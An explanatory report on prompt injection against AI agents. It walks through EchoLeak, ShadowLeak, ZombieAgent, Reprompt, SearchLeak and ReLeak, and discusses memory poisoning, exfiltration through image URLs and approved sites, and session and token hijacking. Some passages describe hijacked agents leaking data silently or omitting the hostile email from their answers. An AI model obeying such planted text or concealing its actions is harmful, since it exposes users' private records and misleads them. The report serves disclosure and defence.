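Cleaning up after an attack could be difficult. In all five systems, Yang and colleagues found the planted content in later memory entries too, for instance because the agent had acted on it and then recorded what it did. Copies might remain even if the clinic deleted the hostile email and the first false note. Turning memory off would avoid the problem but make the agent less capable. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that storing and retrieving memories aggressively improves an agent's performance on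 long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. It adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a similar attack on databases that dates from the 1990s. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A badly written website pastes a visitor's entry, such as a name, into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who enters SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, and may be able to read or delete the whole database.

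Programmers largely solved this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's entry separately. The database treats the entry only as a value to fill the gap, whatever it contains.

In 2022 Willison hoped language models could have something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had separate inputs and was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate inputs would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to achieve given how models worked at the time.

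In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads security professionals to expect the same kind of fix. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can enforce the distinction. In a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", a token being the small unit of text that the model predicts. Filters, training and markers all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

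David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputies that the five-country guidance also warns about. Programmers can normally fix a program that is a confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion less likely and limit the damage. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do the job without a language model.

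Experiments by Choi and colleagues support the view that defences against database attacks don't work as well for language models. An attacker who targets a database has to use its exact syntax, so a program can block the attack by neutralising a few specific characters. Models don't require exact syntax, and imitations that ordinary software would reject still misled them. Choi and colleagues also tested removing every suspicious character from untrusted text. In one common data format, this cut the attack success rate to 3% or less, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72% because web addresses and file names contain the same characters.

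David C's argument from next-token prediction is weaker, because the way a model produces text doesn't rule out its learning to treat sources differently. GPT-5.2's results on the older attacks suggest that training can help somewhat. But training doesn't guarantee protection against every possible input, as a parameterised query does, so an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version works. For a clinic that receives mail from anyone, the lack of a guarantee probably matters more than whether a perfect model is possible in theory.

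The main reply to this pessimism is that ordinary software outside the model can enforce the boundary by restricting what an agent may do after it has read a stranger's text. David C recommends putting more effort into such safeguards than into keeping malicious content out. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, while the clinic's assistant was reading a patient's email, it could do only what that patient could do, so it couldn't search other people's records.

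Choi and colleagues tested a stricter design that tracks where each piece of data came from and limits how the agent may use it. It stopped all 108 data injections, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, down from 86.5%. They expect that writing the rules for such a system will be considerably harder for real work than for a benchmark.

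## How can an attack succeed without a click?

A zero-click attack doesn't require the victim to act on the malicious content, such as by opening a message, following a link, downloading an attachment or approving a request. The victim may still trigger the attack by doing something else. In most published cases, the victim later asks the agent an ordinary question, and the agent reads the attacker's message while looking for the answer.

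Companies that publicise these attacks sometimes use the term more loosely. When the security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT, it said attackers could take data "without any clicks, prompts or visible signs of compromise". But Radware's technical account, *ShadowLeak*, describes an attack that works only after the user gives the agent a task that involves reading mail. A user who connected a mailbox but never gave the agent such a task would have been safe from this attack.

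Some business products include agents that start work whenever an email arrives, so an attack on them doesn't require the user to ask anything. The attacker can also choose when to send the message, such as at night, when nobody is watching the mailbox.

### No moment to refuse

Organisations usually train staff to check who sent an email and to avoid opening attachments or links they don't trust. This advice works when an attack needs a person to act, because a careful person then has a chance to stop. With an agent, the dangerous step is the model reading the text, and nobody decides for each message whether the model should read it.

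Suppose a receptionist at the clinic notices an odd message and, as trained, leaves it unopened. That afternoon, the receptionist asks the assistant which patients want to move their appointments. The assistant searches the mailbox and reads the odd message along with the rest. The receptionist was not careless and could not have known that a routine question would bring the message into the assistant's context.

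### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs discovered it. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public material. They didn't reproduce it, and they inferred some of their conclusions about Microsoft's filters.

Copilot answers questions about an organisation by searching the user's mail and files for relevant passages. The attacker in EchoLeak had no account at the organisation and could not put questions to Copilot, but could send an employee an email. The email was plain text without malware, so ordinary mail security had little to detect.

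If the employee later asked Copilot a question that the email seemed to match, Copilot might retrieve the email. Willison (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that Aim Labs wrote the email so that Copilot would retrieve it for many likely questions. The planted text then steered Copilot into including confidential information in its answer, in a form that sent it to the attacker's server.

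Microsoft had several protections, and Aim Labs got past each of them. A classifier was supposed to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed an email that read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every form of link. If Aim Labs had defeated only these two protections, the attack would still have needed a click, because no data would leave until the employee followed the link.

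The attack needed no click because a browser loads the images on a page automatically, and the request for an image can carry data. Microsoft had restricted Copilot's pages to images from approved sites. However, one of those sites was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from elsewhere, so a request to that service could reach the attacker.

Asking the employee to approve Copilot's actions might not have helped, because Copilot only wrote an answer, which the browser displayed. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Aim Labs also got Copilot to leave the malicious email out of its answer.

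Copilot could read the employee's mail and any file the employee could open. Aim Labs' attack targeted the most sensitive item in Copilot's context, which could include earlier messages in the conversation as well as retrieved documents. The data an attacker received would therefore have depended partly on what the employee was working on. Questions about sensitive subjects, such as salaries, would have put more at risk.

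Microsoft gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and scored it 9.3 out of 10, or critical, on the standard severity scale for software flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or high. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores and says that both records describe a flaw that requires no privileges and no user interaction. The scores don't estimate how likely anyone was to use the flaw.

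Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft called it "AI command injection" in its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

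EchoLeak was newer than similar attacks in that Aim Labs needed no click from the user, and it affected a product that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted by mid-2024. Reddy and Gujral describe it as the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data exfiltration from a production AI system. That seems too strong, because Willison had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products and no customer is known to have lost data through EchoLeak.

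Microsoft has since changed Copilot to remove certain links and images from incoming content, according to Reddy and Gujral. It also reportedly introduced options that restrict Copilot's use of external messages in some situations. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak would have failed if Copilot had been designed never to use mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. An engineering firm could probably accept that rule, but the clinic would find it harder because its assistant mostly reads mail from patients.

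### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

In EchoLeak, data left through the employee's own browser, where the employer's monitoring might have recorded it, but in ShadowLeak that monitoring had no chance of doing so. ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources on a topic and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail so that it can read their mail too.

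Radware tested the attack on a mailbox containing a personnel message with an employee's name and address. The researchers sent the mailbox an email with planted text, which an attacker could make invisible to a human reader. The user then asked the agent to research the day's mail about a new employee process. The agent read both messages and sent the employee's details in a request to a web address the researchers controlled. Nothing on the user's screen showed this.

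Radware's first attempts failed. The agent recognised plain requests to send personal data as malicious. In later attempts, it often refused to open the suspicious address or left out the data. The researchers kept revising the email until the attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests. That rate applies to the final email in their own set-up and is a poor guide to how often an attacker's first email would work, though a patient attacker could revise an email in the same way.

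Because Deep Research runs in OpenAI's cloud, OpenAI's servers made the request that carried the data. The request therefore bypassed a company's web gateway, browser rules and monitoring software on staff computers. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open directly, whereas ChatGPT limited which sites it would display images from.

Radware says in its announcement that the attack leaves no network-level evidence. This is true for the customer, but OpenAI may well have records of what its own servers did. If the clinic used such a service, it would probably depend on the provider to discover and report a leak. Radware was developing a product to protect agents, so it had a commercial reason to stress this problem, but the customer lacks evidence because the agent runs on OpenAI's servers.

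Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

Eight days later, Radware reported a successor. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses so that it couldn't add stolen data to them, but the researchers found a way to leak data without altering them. As before, a single email was enough once the user asked ChatGPT to do something with Gmail, and the data left from OpenAI's servers before the user saw anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware (2026) made the flaw public on 8 January.

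ZombieAgent also included an attack on ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had tried to keep memory separate from connected accounts within a conversation, but the separation worked in only one direction. Radware used a file to plant rules in memory that made ChatGPT leak data before answering each message, even in new conversations. The victim had to share the file with ChatGPT once, so the memory attack wasn't zero-click. Radware blurs this distinction in its announcement when it says a single email could start a lasting, spreading attack.

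In another demonstration, Radware changed the medical history that ChatGPT had stored about a user, which led to misleading medical advice.

The researchers also showed how the attack could spread. The hijacked agent sent them addresses from the victim's inbox, and their server could then send the malicious email to those addresses. Radware compares this to a computer worm, but the attack would spread only through recipients who had also connected their mail to ChatGPT and then used it.

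### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Two flaws in Microsoft's assistants in 2026 required one click. The security company Varonis found the first in Copilot Personal, the consumer version. Varonis' *Reprompt* explains that a link to a genuine Microsoft address could carry text that Copilot would run as if the user had typed it. The victim was already logged in, so Copilot didn't ask for a password.

After the click, the attacker's server could keep sending Copilot instructions based on its earlier answers, even if the victim closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against leaking data covered only the initial web request. An attacker could have asked where the victim lived, which files they had opened that day or what they had discussed with Copilot. The original link did not reveal what data the attacker was after. Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’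 Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026).

Varonis points out that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, didn't require the victim to ask Copilot anything. A one-click attack can therefore require as little from the victim as a zero-click one, but the victim has a chance to refuse because they must click something the attacker supplied. With Reprompt that chance was small, because anyone who checked the link would have seen that it led to a real Microsoft site.

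Reprompt also differed from EchoLeak in that Copilot received the attacker's text in the place reserved for the user's own request. Even a model that perfectly separated its user's words from retrieved mail would have followed the text, because the service had already labelled it as the user's.

Varonis said that Reprompt did not affect business customers who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Five months later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described a similar attack on that product. It used a flaw in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, calendars and shared files. As with Reprompt, Copilot treated text in a link to a real Microsoft site as an instruction. The researchers were surprised that this worked, given the extra protections business customers are supposed to have.

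SearchLeak also relied on two older kinds of web flaw. Microsoft's software made Copilot's answers safe to display only once they were complete, but the browser began loading images while Copilot was still writing. The list of approved image sites also included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which could fetch content from an attacker's server. EchoLeak had used the same sort of gap through a different Microsoft service.

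One click could have exposed anything the victim could find through Copilot, including salary information, meeting notes and security codes sent by email. An attacker might have used those codes to get into other accounts.

The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical but gave it a numerical score of only 6.5. Microsoft scored EchoLeak as much more severe, whereas the National Vulnerability Database gave both flaws 7.5. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of active exploitation.

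### Cases from the second half of 2026

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome and agents' stored memory, and Constantin attributes all four attacks to the same flaw.

In August, Varonis disclosed another one-click flaw in Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* describes how Copilot's answers revealed the weakness when the researchers asked it how it worked. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025, but Microsoft didn't fix it until mid-August, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw in those eight months.

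Researchers have found both zero-click and one-click flaws in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a zero-click attack that extracted project records and internal documents despite controls that let an organisation restrict Rovo's web searches. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reported in August that Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw that let one crafted link make Rovo leak company data.

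The most recent case again involves Microsoft 365 Copilot. On 3 December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three new zero-click attacks found by Cato AI Labs. All three begin with an email that the victim never opens. As in EchoLeak, the planted text takes effect when they make a legitimate request and Copilot retrieves the email.

One of the three attacks sent data out through an image, another through a link to a saved file, and the third through code that Copilot ran. Microsoft's documentation said that the isolated environment where that code runs blocked outbound traffic, but the block failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The image attack sent the data to the attacker's server through Bing, as Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) explains. Microsoft patched the three routes on 17 September, 11 November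 and 15 November, and Cato AI Labs knows of no exploitation.

### Repairs and repeated flaws

| Flaw | Product | What the victim does | Repaired | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks an ordinary question | May 2025 | June 2025 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | Asks for research that includes their mail | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent (email attack) | ChatGPT | Asks for help with Gmail | December 2025 | January 2026 |
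| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise | Clicks a link | By June 2026 | June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | Clicks a link | August 2026 | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asks an ordinary question | September–November 2026 | December 2026 |

Microsoft and OpenAI repaired every flaw in the table, but researchers then found similar ones in the same or closely related products. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team that discovered both EchoLeak and ReLeak as saying that "too little progress has been made". ReLeak supports this view, because it sent data out through Bing even though Microsoft had already dealt with one attack that used Bing and another that used a different Microsoft service.

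The Ars Technica article *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* compares such repairs to redesigning a highway guardrail after a small car crashes, without considering larger vehicles. ZombieAgent fits this comparison because OpenAI blocked ShadowLeak's method, altering web addresses, but ChatGPT could still read a stranger's email and then contact a stranger's server.

Copilot and ChatGPT are obvious targets for researchers because so many people use them, and a team that has studied a product once has a head start the next time. The number of discoveries therefore isn't evidence that they are less secure than their competitors. The repairs helped somewhat by forcing researchers to find new routes, and Radware needed several attempts to get past ChatGPT's existing safeguards. But the extra work may not deter someone who wants a clinic's patient records.

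Repairs on the provider's servers protect all customers at once. But they take time, from about seven weeks for ShadowLeak to about eight months for CoSnitch, and customers usually learn of a flaw only afterwards. From January to May 2025, Microsoft knew that an email could make Copilot leak data, while the organisations using it were unaware. The clinic should assume that its assistant has a similar flaw today.

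## How does personal data leave through an agent?

When an agent reads a patient's file, an attacker gets the data only if it then reaches somewhere the attacker can see. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides such attacks into a source, a way to influence the agent, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In data exfiltration, the sink is a capability that can send data out. A defender can list these capabilities more easily than the messages that might mislead the agent, because the agent has a limited number of tools, while attackers can reword a message endlessly.

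### Web addresses and images

When a browser opens a page, it sends the site the full address, which sites commonly log. An address can include extra values, such as the words typed into a search box. In the attack the AEPD describes, planted text gets the agent to collect sensitive information, such as passwords stored in Microsoft's SharePoint, and attach it to the address of an image on the attacker's server. When the agent tries to load the image, the data appears in the server's log.

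An agent may leak personal data without any sign of it in its answer. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that automatically previewed web pages. The agent leaked data in 88% of 480 runs, and its answer looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks. It used a small open model, had few instructions and held the secret data directly in its context, so the 88% figure is a poor guide to commercial products. But the 95% figure suggests that checking only what an agent tells its user would miss most leaks of this kind.

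One safeguard is to stop the software that displays the agent's answers from loading outside images. Chat apps need a similar restriction on link previews. PromptArmor warns that apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview as soon as a link appears in a message, so data can leave without a click. Willison (2024) noted that programs posting to Slack can turn off these previews for their own messages.

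### Mail, shared files and forms

The clinic's assistant could leak data by email, even without a web browser. Other agents could leak it by sharing files or filling in forms. Removing the email tool would make the assistant much less useful, so the clinic has to restrict how the assistant uses it.

The AEPD suggests requiring an explicit action by the user before an agent sends data to third parties or in bulk. It also recommends checking the values the model passes to a tool and automatically stopping an agent that tries to read or send data on a large scale.

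The clinic's mail program could also block any email that would send a patient's results to an address that isn't in that patient's record. Checking only that the address belongs to some patient would be weaker, because if the attacker were also a patient, the assistant could include someone else's results in a reply to the attacker's usual address.

An agent can leak data even through a message to its own user. Willison described in May 2026 how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval. The message could contain external images, and opening it could send data to an attacker.

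An agent can also write data somewhere the attacker can read it later, such as a public comment or a shared document. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* rates writing as high risk when the result is widely visible or it is unclear who can see it, even in a trusted app. OpenAI advises against enabling such actions unless only trusted people can see the results. The clinic could apply this test by letting the assistant add notes to an internal record but not to a calendar that patients can open.

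### Slow leakage

In slow leakage, which the AEPD calls model leakage, the attacker pieces the secret together from ordinary answers, so the data doesn't have to be sent to an unusual destination. Response times and differences in the system's behaviour can also reveal information.

Suppose a man sees his neighbour leaving the clinic on a Tuesday. He asks the assistant which staff work on Tuesdays and, in another message, what each of them treats. If only the diabetes nurse works that day, he can guess why his neighbour was there. The assistant has not opened the neighbour's record, and both answers might be on the clinic's website.

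The AEPD recommends looking for connections between questions and monitoring patterns over long periods. It also suggests revealing less about the system's reasoning and rules, and giving generic answers to questions about how the system works. This last measure seems sensible because, in CoSnitch, Copilot's answers helped researchers find a weakness.

These controls are harder to apply than a block on images. The clinic would have to recognise that several messages came from the same person, and keeping them for comparison would create another store of personal data. The AEPD gives no measurements of how often slow leakage succeeds or how well the controls work. Keeping unnecessary data out of the agent's reach is probably more dependable, although it wouldn't help with the diabetes nurse's timetable.

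### Data loss prevention

Many organisations already use data loss prevention software, which searches outgoing mail, uploads and web traffic for known patterns, such as card numbers. It can catch an employee who attaches a list of patients to the wrong email, but an agent's leaks are harder to catch for several reasons.

Software that detects personal data by matching patterns may miss some of it. A sentence about somebody's miscarriage is extremely sensitive but contains no number for the software to recognise. A hijacked agent may also split or disguise the data. When Lan and colleagues tested leaks split across several requests, the share of runs in which the first request contained sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. Splitting also made the attacks less reliable, because the model had more steps to get wrong.

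Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, built a guard that searched an agent's outgoing data for a secret. An improved version stopped every disguise they had designed it to recognise, but let through a third of the attempts in a further set. Lan and colleagues tested two content filters that let nothing out, but the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other, compared with all runs without a defence. The filters therefore had few attempts to block, so the result is weak evidence that they can prevent leaks.

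The software may also miss data that leaves from a system it doesn't monitor. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers, which the customer couldn't monitor. Even if the clinic's own software inspects a message, the transfer may look normal because the assistant emails patient data every day.

### Allow-lists of destinations

An allow-list checks only where data is going, so it doesn't need to recognise the data itself. Ordinary software compares the destination of each request with the list and refuses any request whose destination isn't on it, so the model's mistakes don't affect the decision. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, this software is a proxy that runs outside the agent's restricted environment and asks the user about new destinations.

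OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes similar settings for Codex. Developers can turn internet access off or limit it to listed sites. They can also restrict the agent to requests that fetch information rather than submit it. This makes uploads harder, but data can still leave in the web address of a page the agent requests.

Lan and colleagues compared an allow-list of sites with instructions to the model, using 30 runs for each defence. Without a defence, every run leaked data. Telling the model to treat web content only as data reduced leaks to two-thirds of runs, while putting markers around the content made no difference. The allow-list blocked every attempt, but the researchers had deliberately chosen an attacker's site that was clearly outside the list.

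Rahman and Kim also found that rewording an attack could make GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, leak a secret it had kept when the attacks were worded openly. They then tested several defences against the reworded attacks. The table combines two experiments with different agents, so only results for the same model are comparable.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that leaked the secret |
|---|---|---|
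| GPT-4o | Ordinary confidentiality instruction | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction that forbids disclosure in any form | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Instruction that names forbidden actions, without "in any form" | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Separate input for untrusted text | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecAlign, a form of training against injection | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Closed allow-list | 0% |
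| Llama 3.1 8B | Split between planning and reading | 0% |

None of 120 attacks succeeded when the confidentiality instruction was worded broadly, but nearly half did when Rahman and Kim removed its catch-all phrase. A clinic that relied on such an instruction would be trusting the model to interpret one phrase correctly in every situation.

The allow-list had zero leaks because it blocks unapproved sites, and Rahman and Kim counted a leak when the secret went to one. The result confirms that disguising the data doesn't help the attacker, but it doesn't cover approved sites that pass data on.

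The split design uses one model to plan the agent's actions without seeing the web page, and another to read the page without access to the secret. Rahman and Kim report no leaks in 210 trials, but also mention one slip by the planner in 100 trials. The agent kept 90% of its usefulness, measured on only ten summaries of harmless pages. Rahman and Kim expect larger losses on tasks where the plan depends on the page's content.

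The experiments were also much simpler than an agent's work in a clinic. The agent took only one step, so the results don't show what happens when it tries again after a refusal or spreads data over several actions. The secret was an invented string that the task didn't require. A patient's test results are harder to protect because the assistant may need to send them to a specialist but not to anyone else. The models were old or small by the standards of late 2026, and Rahman and Kim say researchers should repeat the measurements as models change.

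The risk may be lower in finished products. Rahman and Kim tried some of their attacks on ChatGPT, and all 48 valid attempts failed, even though the same attacks had worked on GPT-4o alone. They couldn't tell whether a filter, a different model or some other safeguard was responsible. They also didn't test ChatGPT with connected accounts, the setup that matters most for the risk to a mailbox.

### Permitted sites and the open web

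An allow-list usually approves a whole site, even if strangers control parts of it. In January 2026, Willison described an attack that made the email assistant Superhuman send the contents of dozens of sensitive messages to an attacker's Google Form. The attack worked because Superhuman allowed images from the Google site that also hosts forms. Superhuman has since fixed the flaw.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork had a similar problem. Its default list of approved sites included Anthropic's own service for developers, and PromptArmor showed that an attacker with an account there could receive a user's files. A narrower rule would approve only the user's own account at a service, but a list of site names can't distinguish between accounts.

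A list of trusted domains can also go out of date. Salesforce, which sells customer-record software, still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered the domain and received data about sales contacts from Salesforce's agent. Salesforce corrected its list and added a mechanism to stop the agent from creating links to untrusted sites.

Suppliers warn customers about this weakness. Anthropic says that allowing a broad domain such as GitHub, a site where people publish code, may let data escape, and that its filter doesn't inspect the traffic. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, gives the same warning about content that users upload. The software that enforces a list can also fail. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's isolation software that left the network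 unrestricted when the list of permitted sites was empty. An empty list is the strictest setting, so anyone who chose it might have had no protection until Anthropic patched the bug.

Some tasks can't use a closed list of sites. If a receptionist asks the assistant to find a physiotherapist near a patient's home, nobody knows in advance which sites it will need. The clinic could give the web search to a separate agent that has no access to the mailbox, though the search terms might reveal where the patient lives. Rahman and Kim didn't measure how many real tasks would work with a closed list.

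### Checks on individual addresses

OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to reach the open web without trusting whole sites. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two objections to trusting a list of well-known sites. Many of those sites can redirect a visitor elsewhere, so checking the first address may miss the final destination. A strict list also produces frequent warnings, which people learn to click through.

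OpenAI instead checks whether the exact address was already public. It keeps an index of addresses that its crawler has found without access to anyone's conversations or accounts. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's data. Otherwise ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI says in its March post on prompt injection that the warning can show the information the agent would send and ask for confirmation.

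This protects only against leaks of data in the address. The agent can still read planted text on the page. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that small leaks also remain possible, because the agent's choice of public pages can convey information. The blog suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session, which would limit such leaks but not end them.

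OpenAI also took a long time to get this far. The researcher behind Embrace The Red reported the underlying problem in early 2023. Microsoft generally blocked such images in Bing Chat that May, but OpenAI didn't add its first protection until December, and it strengthened that protection around August 2025. In the meantime, the researcher found ways to bypass the check and found that some ChatGPT apps didn't use it.

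According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only web addresses that have already appeared in its context, for example in the user's message or in search results, so it can't make one up. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and recommends turning the web fetch tool off or limiting it to known sites if data exfiltration is a concern.

In July, Willison (2026) reported that Ayush Paul had found a gap in this rule. The Claude app could also follow links in pages it had already opened, and Paul used this to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself, and it stopped the tool from following such links. Willison had earlier pointed out that many applications developers build on Claude paste strangers' text into the user's message, and the rule then treats any address in that text as if the user had supplied it.

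### Lockdown Mode

Some users may prefer losing features to relying on these checks. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional mode for organisations, including those that use ChatGPT for Healthcare. OpenAI began extending it to personal and smaller business accounts on 4 June.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so its browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The mode turns off Deep Research, in which Radware found ShadowLeak, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files and limits the images in its answers. Willison (2026) welcomed the design because it uses fixed restrictions instead of relying on a model to detect attacks.

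On personal and smaller business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and writing through connected apps where these conflict with its protections. In larger organisations, it doesn't automatically turn off all apps and actions, and administrators decide which remain available. OpenAI says that even reading from a trusted app carries some risk, because it gives an attacker more data to steal if there is another way to send it out.

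Lockdown Mode doesn't stop prompt injection itself. Planted text in an uploaded file can still cause a wrong answer. The mode also leaves memory and Codex's network access unchanged. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that data can't escape, and its announcement and help page give no leak rates for the mode.

The clinic could use Lockdown Mode to let staff summarise letters they upload themselves. If the clinic also wanted the assistant to answer patients automatically, an administrator would have to let the assistant send mail, which is one of the ways data can leave that the mode is meant to block.

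## What is session hijacking when an agent is logged in for its user?

Session hijacking means using somebody else's logged-in access. In its older form, a thief copies a cookie or an access token and uses it from another computer. In the form the AEPD describes, the attacker plants text that steers an agent already logged in. The agent then acts for the attacker with its own cookies and tokens, so the attacker never has the credential.

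A thief who copies the session cookie from a receptionist's browser at the clinic can read whatever the receptionist can read until the cookie expires or the mail service cancels it. But the thief's requests come from an unfamiliar computer, so the service may notice. If a hostile email steers the clinic's assistant instead, the requests come from the usual place with the usual token. The attacker is limited to what the planted text can make the assistant do, and the assistant may not follow it. Cancelling the receptionist's session would stop the thief, but not an assistant with its own token. The clinic would have to stop the assistant and find the hostile text, including any copies in the assistant's memory.

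Either form of hijacking can lead to the other. An attacker who steers an agent may get it to hand over a login code, and one who steals the token that controls an agent can give it orders directly.

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' other systems, including the customer records they kept in Salesforce. In August 2025, thieves used those tokens to copy the records.

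Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes how the intruders got the customers' tokens. From March to June 2025, they had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found that they had used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to look for secrets. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens. When CyberScoop reported on the findings, Salesloft had not explained how the intruders first entered the GitHub account.

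Because the thieves had the tokens, they didn't need a password or a mistake by any customer. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the exports from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves queried support cases, sales opportunities and user records, which held names, email addresses and phone numbers. They then searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Security specialists call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to reach others.

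The thieves also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that customers had connected to Drift.

Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The real number of victims is probably between the two, because the first figure counts organisations that may have lost data and the second counts only companies that came forward.

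On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce. Salesloft asked customers to reconnect the two products but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not tell them that thieves already had their tokens. It also said customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to the product as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, after changing credentials, shortening sessions on its internal systems and reducing privileges.

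Neither Google nor Salesloft reported any prompt injection, and the chat's language model seems not to have been involved. Drift was a valuable target because it held many companies' tokens. Any supplier that stores tokens for its customers' agents is a similar target.

### OpenClaw's token flaw

OpenClaw, the agent that the Dutch regulator warned about, normally runs on the user's computer. The user controls it through a browser page, which connects to a program called the gateway and sends it a stored token as proof of identity. NVD's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) records that, in versions before 2026.1.29, the page accepted a gateway address from a link, connected to it without asking the user and sent the token there. One click on a malicious link could therefore give an attacker the token.

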